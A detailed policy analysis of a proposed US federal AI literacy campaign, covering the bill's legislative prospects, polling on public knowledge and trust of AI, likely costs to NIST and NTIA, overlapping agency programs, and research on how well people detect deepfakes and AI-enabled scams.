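Obernolte backed two much broader AI proposals in 2026, and neither appears to include the campaign. Ted Lieu introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, H.R. 8516, on 27 April with Obernolte as cosponsor. The table of contents in Bill Sponsor's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a tracking site's copy of the text, lists sections on AI literacy in schools, scholarships, community colleges and resources for small businesses, but none on a public campaign.

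The closest provision in the bill's opening sections concerns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. One of the center's purposes would be to help governments, universities, companies and the public better understand problems with AI's reliability, security and safety. The center could publish consumer guides for this purpose, but it would not have to advertise on television, reach older people or explain anyone's legal rights.

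Obernolte and Trahan wanted comments on their June draft of the Great American AI Act before formally introducing it, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Seven of the draft's education sections match headings in the April bill, in the same order, according to the office's section summary, so nobody seems to have reconsidered the campaign when writing the draft.

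The common source may be the House AI task force that Obernolte and Lieu led. Both proposals have a section on the task force's AI literacy work, which concentrates on schools and teachers. The campaign bill began separately in the Senate. Its separate origin would explain why Obernolte could support the campaign and still leave it out of both proposals, though the other authors may not have wanted it, or Obernolte may have preferred to keep it separate.

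The next bill, the FRONTIER Act, was narrower still. It grew out of the Great American AI Act framework, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It concerns oversight of companies that develop advanced AI, so a consumer campaign would not fit easily in it.

### The bill's prospects

H.R. 7151 and S. 1699 are unlikely to become law before they expire. The House can suspend its rules and pass a bill that no committee has reported, but this takes a two-thirds majority and the cooperation of its leaders. The Senate can pass a minor bill quickly by unanimous consent, but any senator can block it. Both chambers would have to act in the last weeks of the Congress, when members want to pass hundreds of other bills.

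The annual defense bill is a more realistic route. In July the House and Senate still had to negotiate a final version to pass by the end of the year, according to *Internet Infrastructure Policy Brief* (2026) from the trade group i2Coalition. In early December Congress was still considering whether to include chip export controls, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). Rounds, one of the campaign's sponsors, sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee and has experience with this route, having tried to attach two AI amendments to the 2024 defense bill. However, Obernolte's press releases up to early November do not mention any attempt to add the campaign to the bill.

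If the bill expires, most of its Senate sponsors will still be in office and could reintroduce it. The terms of Young, Schatz and Kelly run until January 2029. Rounds, Barragán and Obernolte all had terms ending in January 2027 and could return only by winning in November 2026. If they left, any other member could introduce the same text, but a House version without Obernolte would lose its best-known Republican supporter on AI.

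The sponsors could reintroduce S. 1699 without changing any dates, because every deadline in it runs from enactment or from the start of the campaign. However, the legislative process would start over, and former cosponsors would have to sign on again.

The House version was not introduced until 20 January 2026, more than halfway through the current Congress. Introducing the House and Senate versions together in January 2027, at the start of the next Congress, would give the House committee about a year longer to consider the bill.

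## What problem is the bill meant to solve, and is public information the right remedy?

The sponsors argue that AI has spread through workplaces, consumer products and online content faster than people have come to understand or trust it. Rep. Nanette Barragán's office says in its announcement that one in five workers use AI in some part of their job, and that only 13% of adults feel they have much control over how AI is used in their lives. The sponsors want the Commerce Department to improve public understanding and trust by providing clear, accessible information.

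They are right that most people know little about how AI works. But neither figure measures knowledge, and there is little evidence that people who learn about AI come to trust it more or feel more in control of it.

### Where the two figures come from

The 13% figure comes from Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, which reports on a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults. Pew asked how much control people thought they had over *whether* AI is used in their lives. Thirteen percent said a great deal or quite a bit, 30% said some, and 57% said not much or none. The sponsors wrote "how" instead of "whether," perhaps because Pew used "how" when reporting that 61% wanted more control. The difference matters because someone can choose how to use a chatbot but have no say in whether an insurer uses AI to assess a claim.

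The announcement gives no source for the figure on workers, but it matches a Pew Research Center survey of 5,010 workers conducted from 2 to 8 September 2025. In that survey, 21% said they did at least some of their work with AI, up from 16% about a year earlier. Another 65% said they didn't use it much or at all. The sponsors' claim that many of these workers get little guidance is plausible, but they cite no evidence for it.

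One in five is probably too low by now. In February 2026, 38% of employed adults said they used chatbots for tasks at work, according to another Pew report, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, which summarizes an online survey of 5,154 adults, reports that the share using any AI for work had reached 44% by August 2026, up from 32% in late 2024. Wording explains some of the gap between these figures and the 21%, since a worker who asks a chatbot one question a month might not claim to do "some" work with AI. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults had jobs that require them to use AI. The sponsors' point about guidance is strongest for these workers, who can't avoid the technology.

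### How much people know

Nearly all adults have heard of AI. In February 2026, 48% had heard a lot about it, up from 26% in 2022, and another 48% had heard a little, according to *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). About half of adults use chatbots, but only 18% of all adults are extremely or very confident in their ability to use them.

Polls differ on whether people feel they know more about AI than before. In a Quinnipiac University poll (2026), 45% of adults felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, down slightly from 47% a year earlier. In the Rutgers survey, the share who said they understood the basics rose from 50% in late 2024 to 59% in 2026.

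Tests are more informative. The Rutgers researchers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and the average score was 48%. Someone guessing between two answers would average 50%, though people who admit they don't know would score lower. Daily users averaged 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. This is the best evidence for the sponsors' case, because it means people don't learn how AI works just by using it. However, the sample came from an online panel that people choose to join, and the researchers reweighted it to match the population.

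*How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analyzes a survey of 2,301 adults conducted by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research in August 2025. While 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text, only 28% knew that a chatbot answers by predicting which words should come next. The most common mistake, made by 45%, was thinking that it looks up the exact answer in a database. Regular users were just as likely to be wrong.

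People who believe that a chatbot retrieves verified facts have less reason to check its answers. Many chatbots now search the web before they reply, which makes the belief less mistaken than it used to be. But they still generate the reply, and can misreport what they found.

People do better on practical questions. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. About 74% agreed that AI might be wrong even when it gives a definitive answer, and 53% had seen it give a wrong answer that sounded real. About 40% knew what it means for AI to be "hallucinating," or making things up. A campaign could therefore focus less on the fact that AI makes mistakes and more on when it makes them. For example, 18% believed that a well-written prompt always gets a true answer, and another 31% neither agreed nor disagreed.

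### Would information give people more control?

Better information might not change the 13% figure. Even among AI experts, few say they have much control over AI in their own lives, according to Pew Research Center's *Artificial intelligence in daily life* (2025).

Some Formula 1 drivers, for example, complained in 2026 about AI helping to decide how their engines deployed power at critical moments, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026). These drivers know far more about their cars than most people will ever know about the software that screens their job applications, but they had no way to overrule the AI.

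The campaign could give people more control in some situations, for example by teaching them how to turn off a phone's AI features or challenge a credit decision under existing law. But it could not tell job applicants whether an employer had used AI to assess them. Only the employer or its supplier could do that, and 76% of adults in the Rutgers survey thought employers should have to. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide on its own whom to hire, lend to, admit to college, release on parole or treat first. These people object to how organizations use AI, and explaining how it works wouldn't remove that objection.

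The 13% figure is reasonable to cite for a bill about consent, disclosure or the right to opt out. The Rutgers test scores would support this bill better, but they came out several months after the sponsors' announcement.

### Does learning about AI raise trust or use?

In the seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) mostly found that people who knew less about AI were keener to use it. Most people expect the opposite, as did between 64% and 74% of each of the four groups the researchers asked. All 36 insurance executives they surveyed said they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more.

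The first study compared 27 countries, using job titles, coursework and programming activity to measure AI skills, and an international survey to measure openness to AI products. In countries with twice the skills score, agreement with favorable statements about AI was about six percentage points lower. Adjusting for health, education and income reduced the gap to under four points. This is weak evidence about a public campaign because the number of AI specialists in a country is a poor measure of what ordinary residents know.

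The other six studies gave individuals a test of 17 or 25 multiple-choice questions. The last column of the table shows how much their openness to AI changed, on average, with each additional correct answer.

| Study | Participants | Measure of openness to AI | Change per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for written assignments (1–5) | −0.05 |
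| 3 | 401 online workers | Past use of five kinds of AI tool (1–5) | −0.09 |
| 4 | 1,006 US adults, representative sample | Preference for AI over a person on five tasks (1–7) | −0.10 |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | General readiness to adopt AI (1–7) | −0.04 |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a person on 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.05 |
| 7 | 1,006 members of a consumer panel | The same preference, for tasks that seem to need human qualities (1–7) | −0.12 |
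| 7 | The same panel | The same preference, for tasks that do not (1–7) | +0.08 |

These effects are modest. In study 4, someone with ten more correct answers out of 25 would score about one point lower on the seven-point scale. In study 3, test scores alone accounted for about 7% of the variation in how much people used AI.

Tully and colleagues attribute the pattern to a sense of magic. People who don't know how a program can judge whether a joke is funny may think it has a sense of humor and feel awe, while people who know about pattern matching are less impressed. In study 5, the less knowledgeable participants were more open to AI even though they thought it was less capable and feared it more.

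The reversal in study 7 supports this explanation. Each participant rated either tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, or tasks that don't, such as checking a news outlet's sources. People who knew more about AI were less willing to give it the first kind of task but more willing to give it the second. Knowledge seems to make people more selective about what they use AI for, which is close to what the bill means by consumer literacy.

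The researchers measured what people already knew about AI and did not test the effect of teaching them, which is an important limitation when judging the campaign. People who know more about AI may differ in other ways that affect how they feel about it. Tully and colleagues say that raising AI literacy is difficult, especially in a short time, and that efforts to educate the public may have the unintended effect of making people less open to AI.

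*AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalyzed the data from study 3 and weakens the general claim. It separated writing assistants such as ChatGPT from the other four kinds of tool, which included image generators and meditation apps. The overall link between lower literacy and greater use remained. It was strong for the other tools, where each standard deviation of extra literacy was associated with about one-third lower odds of having tried one. For writing assistants, the link was small and could easily have been due to chance, although it became statistically significant with the original study's control variables. The finding is therefore least certain for chatbots, the AI products people most often have in mind and the ones a campaign would probably discuss most.

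Some surveys show the opposite pattern. Rutgers University's *Survey Highlights an Emerging Divide Over Artificial Intelligence in the U.S.*, based on a late 2024 survey, reports that people with higher incomes and more education know more about AI and are also more likely to use and trust it. But they may simply have jobs in which AI is more useful. The literature review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) also describes mixed results. In some studies people with more computer literacy thought algorithms were fairer, while in others they saw more risk, partly because they knew more about how companies use personal data.

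An experiment is better suited to the question because the researchers decide who gets the lesson. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people role-played a language model in training, and 133 others formed a control group. The first group rated their own AI literacy higher afterward, at 55.2 against 51.4, a medium-sized difference. Trust in AI fell in both groups, perhaps because the materials for both discussed AI's limitations. The experiment was small and relied on self-ratings, but it gives reason to doubt that honest teaching about AI will increase trust.

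Trust in AI seems to go with use more than with knowledge. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organization, found that in November 2025, 80% of people who used AI daily in their personal lives had at least some trust in the information it provides, compared with 20% of people who never used it. NORC suggests that familiarity builds confidence, but it could equally be that people who distrust AI avoid it. Either way, the Rutgers test scores suggest that daily users' greater trust doesn't come from greater understanding.

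### What the bill's supporters want

The bill's supporters have at least three aims. ITIF, the think tank that endorsed the House bill, mainly wants people to use AI more effectively. Its policy manager Hodan Omaar argues that gaps in AI literacy stop people from understanding how to apply the tools, and that practical knowledge and confidence would help them get more economic and social value from AI. Study 7 partly supports this argument if "effective" adoption includes deciding not to use AI for some tasks.

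The senators emphasize trust and safety more. Sen. Mark Kelly's office announced the Senate bill as a way to "boost public trust," and Kelly wants Americans to have the tools to use AI "safely and responsibly." Schatz wants people to benefit from AI while staying vigilant about scams. The consumer advocacy group Consumer Action is among the bill's endorsers, so the bill appeals both to people who want more AI use and to those who want more caution.

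A single campaign can serve both groups, but it can't always increase both trust and vigilance. If the department taught people that a familiar voice on the phone might be fake, they would trust phone calls less, which would show that the lesson had worked. Trust is useful to consumers only when the product is trustworthy, so it would make more sense to ask whether people rely on AI where it works well and check it where it doesn't.

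It isn't clear that trust has fallen much, either. In May 2025, FedScoop's *With trust in AI flagging, senators want Commerce to lead education campaign* described public trust as plummeting. But in the Rutgers surveys, overall confidence that AI would act in the public interest barely changed between late 2024 and August 2026, when it stood at 46%. Trust is still limited, and 58% of Americans in a February poll by YouGov (2026) trusted AI not much or not at all. Concern has grown, according to the Pew Research Center, with 52% more concerned than excited about AI in daily life by June 2026, up from 37% in 2021.

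Within that average, confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The change of administration in January 2025 is a more likely explanation for these opposite shifts than a change in knowledge. If people's trust in AI depends partly on who is in power, a member of the president's cabinet will find it hard to change that trust with a factual campaign.

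### Information or regulation?

Public opposition to the bill is hard to find. FedScoop's article on the Senate version quoted two people criticizing a House Republican proposal to ban state regulation of AI, but neither criticized the education campaign. Grace Gedye, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, said the ban would stop states from dealing with many harms, and Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a giveaway to large technology companies.

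Still, one serious objection is that literacy programs shift responsibility from companies to users. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, its developer can usually do more to prevent the next mistake than millions of users can by double-checking. A company could also cite the government's guidance and blame customers for not following it. The burden would fall hardest on people with little time or confidence to check, who are often the people the campaign is most meant to help.

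A related worry is that the campaign would become an advertisement for AI. The Commerce Department exists partly to promote American business, and the bill requires it to consult AI companies. Some of the supporters' language, such as Rounds's line about keeping the country ahead on AI, adds to the worry.

Companies have a commercial reason not to provide some of this education. Tully and colleagues suggest that firms selling to people who know little about AI may benefit from promoting an "aura of magic" around their products, though they warn against exploiting such customers. A company that benefits from that impression probably won't explain how its products work, but a public campaign could. This is one of the better arguments for a government campaign, as long as the companies it consults don't control the content.

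Most of the public also wants regulation. In a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026, 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Even among heavy users, 63% said too little. In the Rutgers survey, 59% favored strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to encourage innovation.

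Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reported on a poll by Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, which found that people want stronger oversight but are conflicted about how far it should go. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Congress could agree on an education campaign long before it agreed on rules for developers.

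Congress can require companies to disclose information and also educate the public about it. The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 required companies to put nutrition information on most packaged food and told the government to teach shoppers about the labels. Each part made the other more useful. H.R. 7151 provides only for education. One of the state measures that Gedye wanted to protect, a requirement that chatbots disclose they aren't human, would be a small step toward similar labeling for AI.

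A lawmaker can support both public education and regulation of AI, as Obernolte did by also introducing the FRONTIER Act on oversight of advanced AI. The campaign would become a substitute for regulation only if Congress treated it as one, for example by citing it as a reason to reject disclosure rules. Nothing in the bill encourages that, and people who knew more about AI might ask for better rules.

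## What would the campaign cost if Congress adds no money?

A medium-sized campaign would probably cost about $26 million a year, or roughly 8 cents per US resident, judging by the official estimate for a similar campaign on cybersecurity. The Commerce Department would have to find the money in existing budgets, some of which the White House wants to cut. The department could comply for much less without paid advertising.

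### What the funding clause does

S. 1699 ends with a clause under which "no additional funds are authorized to be appropriated" for the campaign. The Commerce Department could still pay for it from its general accounts, because the bill would make running the campaign part of the department's job. It couldn't use money that Congress had set aside for something else, such as a university laboratory, because federal law limits each appropriation to its stated purposes. The department would normally also have to notify the appropriations committees before starting a new program with existing money, which would give their members a chance to object.

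A later Congress could still pay for the campaign. Until it does, all the money for the campaign would come from funds for other work. House rules let members object to appropriations that no law has authorized, but the House often waives those rules.

By contrast, the American Leadership in AI Act, which Obernolte also backs, would authorize $10 million in 2027 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the text on Bill Sponsor.

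### Why "not estimated" doesn't mean zero

The only official cost review of the campaign covers the 2024 version of the bill, S. 4596. *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024), a table of 14 bills published on 6 December by the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, lists S. 4596 as having no effect on revenue or direct spending. Direct spending is money spent under a standing law without a yearly vote, such as Social Security benefits.

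A publicity campaign would normally depend on yearly appropriations, which have a separate column in the table. For S. 4596, that column is marked "Not estimated," so the two zeros don't mean that the campaign would cost nothing.

Other rows in the table show why that would be a mistake. A bill on orbital debris would have authorized $150 million for NASA, and its entry in the column is also "Not estimated." Only one of the 14 bills has a figure in that column. It concerned illness caused by extreme heat, and the figure is $22 million over five years.

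The current versions, H.R. 7151 and S. 1699, probably have no cost estimate. The Congressional Budget Office has to prepare one, where practicable, when a committee orders a bill reported, and neither bill had reached that stage in the latest available records.

### The nearest comparison

In 2023 the same Senate committee approved the American Cybersecurity Literacy Act, S. 2201. It would have directed NIST to run a campaign in several languages on practices such as spotting phishing emails, changing default passwords and using public Wi-Fi safely. The Congressional Budget Office's *S. 2201, American Cybersecurity Literacy Act* (2023) put the cost at $130 million over fiscal years 2024 to 2028. Spending would have been $21 million in the first year, then $25 million, $27 million, $28 million and $29 million.

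The figure covers staff, rent, equipment, contractors, advertising and events. The analysts based it on information from NTIA and on what other federal campaigns cost. Some cost between $10 million and $25 million a year, while the government's tobacco prevention campaigns cost more than $100 million.

A total of $130 million over five years averages $26 million a year, or about 7.6 cents for each of the roughly 340 million US residents. The full five years would cost about 38 cents per person.

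These projections are from 2023, so a campaign that started now would cost somewhat more. The estimate assumed that Congress would need to provide $26 million for 2024, rising by about $1 million a year, for a total of $140 million. Projected spending was only $130 million because agencies pay some bills after the year in which they receive the money. If the yearly amounts kept rising at that rate, a campaign from 2027 to 2031 would need about $155 million.

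The two campaigns also differ in ways that affect the cost:

| | Cybersecurity campaign | AI campaign | Likely effect on the AI campaign's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Mostly stable advice, such as changing default passwords | Products and scams that change quickly, with yearly updates as needed | Higher |
| Audience | The general public | The general public, with separate work for small businesses and people especially exposed to fraud | Higher |
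| Evaluation | No evaluation cost listed in the estimate | Baseline data and four required indicators | Higher |
| Translation | Several languages | Several languages, with machine translation allowed | Lower |
| Duration | Five fiscal years | About four and a half years if the launch takes the full 180 days | Slightly lower |
| Funding | Estimate assumes that Congress provides the money | No new money authorized | Probably a smaller campaign |

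The AI campaign has more to do, so $130 million is more likely to be too low than too high for a campaign with the same reach. But neither bill specifies the reach, which is why the Congressional Budget Office called its own figure uncertain. It said a campaign like the tobacco ones could cost much more, and one like the Transportation Department's railroad-crossing safety reminders could cost less.

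### What NIST and NTIA could afford

NTIA has experience with communications policy but could hardly pay for a campaign of this size. *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*, a Congressional Research Service report (James, 2026), lists the agency's funding as $51.0 million for fiscal year 2026, which ended in September. The White House requested $47.0 million for 2027. A $26 million campaign would use about half of either amount.

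Nearly all of the 2026 money, $50.0 million, was for salaries and expenses, and it seems to have come from other programs. OpenOMB's *Salaries and Expenses*, a record of how the White House budget office released funds for what appears to be this account, lists two transfers of $25 million each, one of them from leftover money for building internet infrastructure. An agency that relies on transfers for its payroll probably has little to spare for television ads.

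NIST's budget for 2026 was $1,847.1 million, but $663.2 million of that was for projects that members of Congress had chosen, often outside the agency. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, shows that its laboratory programs had $843.9 million. For 2027, the White House requested $729.2 million for the laboratories and the House's draft had $725.4 million, each a cut of about 14%.

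The campaign would take about 3% of NIST's 2026 laboratory money, and the programs it would compete with are fairly small. The White House (2026) budget for 2027 allots $42 million to NIST's research on fire and disaster resilience and $20 million to its exploratory research on measurement. NIST's AI center had only $11 million in 2026. The White House wants to raise that to $28 million, mainly for testing AI systems and studying Chinese models. That work would leave the center little time to write educational materials for consumers.

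Staff numbers are falling too. According to the White House figures, NIST's main research account paid for the equivalent of 2,494 full-time employees in 2025. The budget projects 2,275 for 2026 and 2,066 for 2027, a drop of 17% in two years. In 2026, pay and benefits come to about $239,000 per employee, so a campaign team of five would cost roughly $1.2 million a year, not counting advertising or surveys.

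The table compares that team with larger campaigns.

| Yearly cost | What it corresponds to | Cost per resident | Share of NTIA's 2026 funding | Share of NIST's 2026 laboratory funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.2 million | Five employees and nothing else | 0.4 cents | 2% | 0.1% |
| $10 million | The low end of the $10–25 million range | 3 cents | 20% | 1% |
| $26 million | The cybersecurity campaign | 8 cents | 51% | 3% |
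| $100 million | Somewhat less than the tobacco campaigns | 29 cents | 196% | 12% |

The Secretary could also use the department's central management budget. James reports that the White House wants to raise it from $93.6 million to $213.6 million, one of the few increases it requested for Commerce. But that budget also covers the renovation of the department's headquarters, so the increase isn't necessarily available for new programs.

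### What a low-cost version could deliver

A small team at Commerce could build the required website and fill it mostly with existing guidance. Works by federal employees generally have no copyright in the United States, so the department could republish another agency's advice on avoiding scams without paying for it. Machine translation would make the versions in other languages cheap to produce.

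Television and radio would be harder to do cheaply. The bill requires the Secretary to use both, but doesn't say Commerce must buy the airtime. Broadcasters sometimes donate slots for public service announcements, but they tend to donate time they can't sell, so an announcement meant for retired people might run at three in the morning.

Large internet companies could donate advertising as well, and Commerce has general authority to accept gifts that help its work. Some of the biggest sellers of online advertising, including Google and Meta, also develop AI. If the campaign depended on their donations, the department would have a reason to play down the limitations of their products. If it accepted such gifts, it should at least publish the donors' names.

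Philanthropies have money for related work, but it isn't clear that any of it would go to this campaign. Boak (2026) reported in *AI is plowing through the workplace* on the launch of RAISE US, a bipartisan nonprofit with more than $500 million for education and training. That is almost four times the five-year estimate for the cybersecurity campaign. But the group planned to work mainly with states and large employers, not with the federal government.

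Partners could carry much of the material to the public. The bill's small-business duties already rely on them. Besides the development centers and SCORE, the bill names veteran business opportunity centers and Apex Accelerators, which help firms win government contracts. Commerce also has its own networks, but the White House wants to close the Minority Business Development Agency and end funding for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which advises small manufacturers. The House's draft would keep the partnership's $175 million.

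A website and a network of partners would mostly help people who were already looking for advice or in touch with a partner. Someone comparing AI tutoring services might search for a checklist, but few people search for advice on cloned voices before a scammer calls. A lack of advertising money would therefore weaken the fraud warnings most. If Commerce could pay for only one thing, it should probably advertise those warnings to older people.

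### What other agencies already do

Commerce could build on the Labor Department's work, the most similar so far, which began with a framework for teaching AI literacy. Mack and Stockton (2026) sent the framework to state workforce agencies, community colleges, job centers and other training bodies on 13 February 2026, in *The U.S. Department of Labor's Artificial Intelligence Literacy Framework*. The department describes it as a resource for designing programs, so its readers are mainly people who run courses. Commerce could use it to plan its own materials, but would still have to write them for the public.

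The department followed it in late March with a course for the public, which it announced in *US Department of Labor launches ‘Make America AI-Ready’ initiative*. Anyone can enroll for free by texting "READY" to 20202. The lessons arrive by text message over seven days and take about ten minutes a day, according to *DOL Free Artificial Intelligence Literacy Course* (2026), a notice from California's Employment Development Department. The Labor Department built the course with a company called Arist.

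The course is a useful model for a cheap campaign. It works on a basic phone, a private partner helped develop it, and a state agency passed it on within about ten days of the launch. The Labor Department was pleased with the early response, according to GovCIO Media's *DOL’s AI-Ready Initiative Gains Early Traction with Nationwide Rollout*, but it said so only a week after the launch, too early to know whether people had learned anything lasting.

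The course's emphasis also differs from the bill's. Michigan Public (2026) reported that it opens with a question about what people would do with five extra hours a week, and gives spending more time with family or launching an Etsy shop as examples. Its stated goal is to make AI feel like "a tool you actually want to use." That goal fits ITIF's hope of wider adoption better than it fits the bill's campaign, which also has to explain AI's limitations, people's legal rights and fraud. Commerce could link to the course for beginners and spend its own money on those three subjects, which are less likely to make people want to use AI.

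Schools have a separate program under the executive order Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth, which President Trump signed in April 2025. The order set up a White House task force and a national student competition, and in 2026 the U.S. Department of Labor cited it as one of the reasons for its own AI literacy work. The order is mainly for young people and their teachers, so it overlaps little with a campaign for adult consumers.

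There is more overlap in fraud education. The Federal Trade Commission warned in 2023 that scammers were using AI to clone relatives' voices, and its Pass It On program gives older adults material about scams to share with friends. Commerce could reuse this advice. Writing its own version would waste money and could confuse people if the two agencies gave different instructions about where to report a scam.

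Much of the overlap for small businesses is still proposed. The AI for Main Street Act, H.R. 5764, would require small business development centers to offer best practices and advice on evaluating AI, including how to use it to plan for unexpected events, according to The Lobby News' *AI for Main Street Act*. An owner could then take the campaign's checklist to an adviser and ask whether a particular bookkeeping program was worth buying.

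The House passed the AI for Main Street Act in January 2026, and six days later the Senate sent it to its Committee on Small Business and Entrepreneurship. Congress Docket's *AI for Main Street Act* showed no further action in June. The bill faces the same January deadline as the campaign bill. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list updated on 3 August, included only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

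Another bill, the Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act (H.R. 3679), would give NIST the similar job of developing or identifying resources to help small firms with AI, according to Congress Docket's *Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act*. The House passed it on 23 February 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which also has S. 1699. If H.R. 3679 and H.R. 7151 both became law, NIST could write one set of guides to satisfy both, and the campaign would only have to pay for distributing them.

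## Can people be taught to recognise AI-generated media and AI-enabled scams?

Short lessons help people catch more fakes, but they often make people doubt more real media too. In a trial that retested people two weeks later, the benefit had faded. Against scams, the campaign would do better to teach people to verify a request, for example by hanging up and calling back on a number they already have, because that doesn't depend on how good the fake is.

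### How much fraud involves AI

Americans reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). For the first time, the bureau counted complaints that mention AI: 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of these complaints but suffered 39% of the losses. They lost about $112,000 per complaint, compared with about $40,000 across all ages.

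Investment scams accounted for $632 million, or 71%, of the reported losses from AI-related scams. In these, scammers use AI to hold thousands of different conversations at once, or to fake a celebrity's endorsement. Victims reported just over $5 million in losses from "distress" calls, which include the standard example of an AI scam, a call in the cloned voice of a grandchild in trouble. A campaign that warned only about fake voices on the phone would not cover the scams behind most of the reported losses.

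The $893 million figure could be too low, because the FBI thinks many victims don't realize how far AI was involved. It could also be too high, because the FBI's tables count "AI references" and so may include complaints about a fake AI trading fund whose promoters wrote every message themselves. The Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group, estimated AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion by extrapolating from the FBI's data, but no count of losses is that high.

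Most fraud victims never report it. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to a congressional committee, gives 3 million fraud reports and $15.9 billion in reported losses for 2025. It also cites research finding that only 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. After adjusting for underreporting, the commission estimated that fraud could have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, about 16 times the amount reported that year.

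People aged 60 and over reported losing $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, but the FTC estimates their actual losses at $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*. The range is wide mostly because of different assumptions about who doesn't report losses. Adding the FTC and FBI totals together would count some losses twice, because the FTC's database includes complaints made to the FBI. Congress' auditor, GAO, recommended a government-wide estimate and a definition of scams, but the FBI disagreed with those recommendations.

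### How well people tell real from fake

In 2024, Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers on how well people detect deepfakes. Average accuracy was about 56%, with a margin of error that included the 50% expected from guessing. Many of those papers tested generators that are now obsolete, so the figure is best treated as a historical baseline.

Two newer studies of voices used a commercial cloning tool from ElevenLabs. A magician used the company's platform to make the fake robocall from President Biden that discouraged New Hampshire Democrats from voting in January 2024. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) asked 300 listeners whether each clip was real. Another 304 people heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was a clone of the voice in the other, they thought the speaker was the same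 about 80% of the time. A familiar voice is therefore very weak evidence that a caller asking for money is really a relative.

In the second study, *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) tested how well 172 people aged 18 to 30 could detect AI-generated faces and voices. Participants could play each voice only once, which is closer to a phone call. Those who were good at one task were not reliably good at the other, so teaching people to spot fake photographs may not help them spot fake calls.

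In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 US adults silent video clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. *Synthetic Realities* (2026) used 87 viewers to compare three ways of making fake video. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) had 20 reviewers judge footage of crises and let them answer "uncertain." The other studies gave people two choices, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

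| Participants | What they judged | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Cloned voices | 60.8% |
| 300 | Real voices | 67.4% |
| 172 | Voices, half of them cloned | 54.0% |
| 172 | Faces, half of them generated | 65.5% |
| 973 | Everyday videos, half of them generated | 62.5% |
| 87 | Videos generated from a written description | 43% |
| 87 | Real videos that AI had extended beyond the original frame | 49% |
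| 87 | Videos animated from a still image | 79% |
| 87 | Real videos | 64% |
| 20 | Generated crisis videos | 60.3% |
| 20 | Real crisis videos | 71.9% |

People usually do better than chance at telling AI-generated media from real media, but not by enough to rely on. Participants mistook more than half of the videos generated from written descriptions for real footage, and the 20 reviewers labeled real crisis footage "generated" in 22.8% of their judgments. All of these participants knew that some items might be fake. Ivory and colleagues expect people to do worse in ordinary life, when nobody has warned them.

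Results for still images vary more. *What you see is not what you get anymore* describes one study of 50,444 people who were right about 75% of the time, and another of 3,002 people in several countries who scored slightly below 50% on images. The choice of images probably explains much of the difference. A review of eye-tracking research, *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, found that detection gets harder as visible flaws disappear, which makes leaflets about what to look for less useful.

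AI-generated text is even harder for most people to recognise. Diel and colleagues put average accuracy at 52%. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) cites research showing that readers use poor clues, such as taking first-person pronouns as a sign of a human author. Practice may help. In 2025 Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer tested people who often use chatbots for writing, and the majority vote of five of them was wrong on only one of 300 articles, but few of the people a campaign most needs to reach have that much practice.

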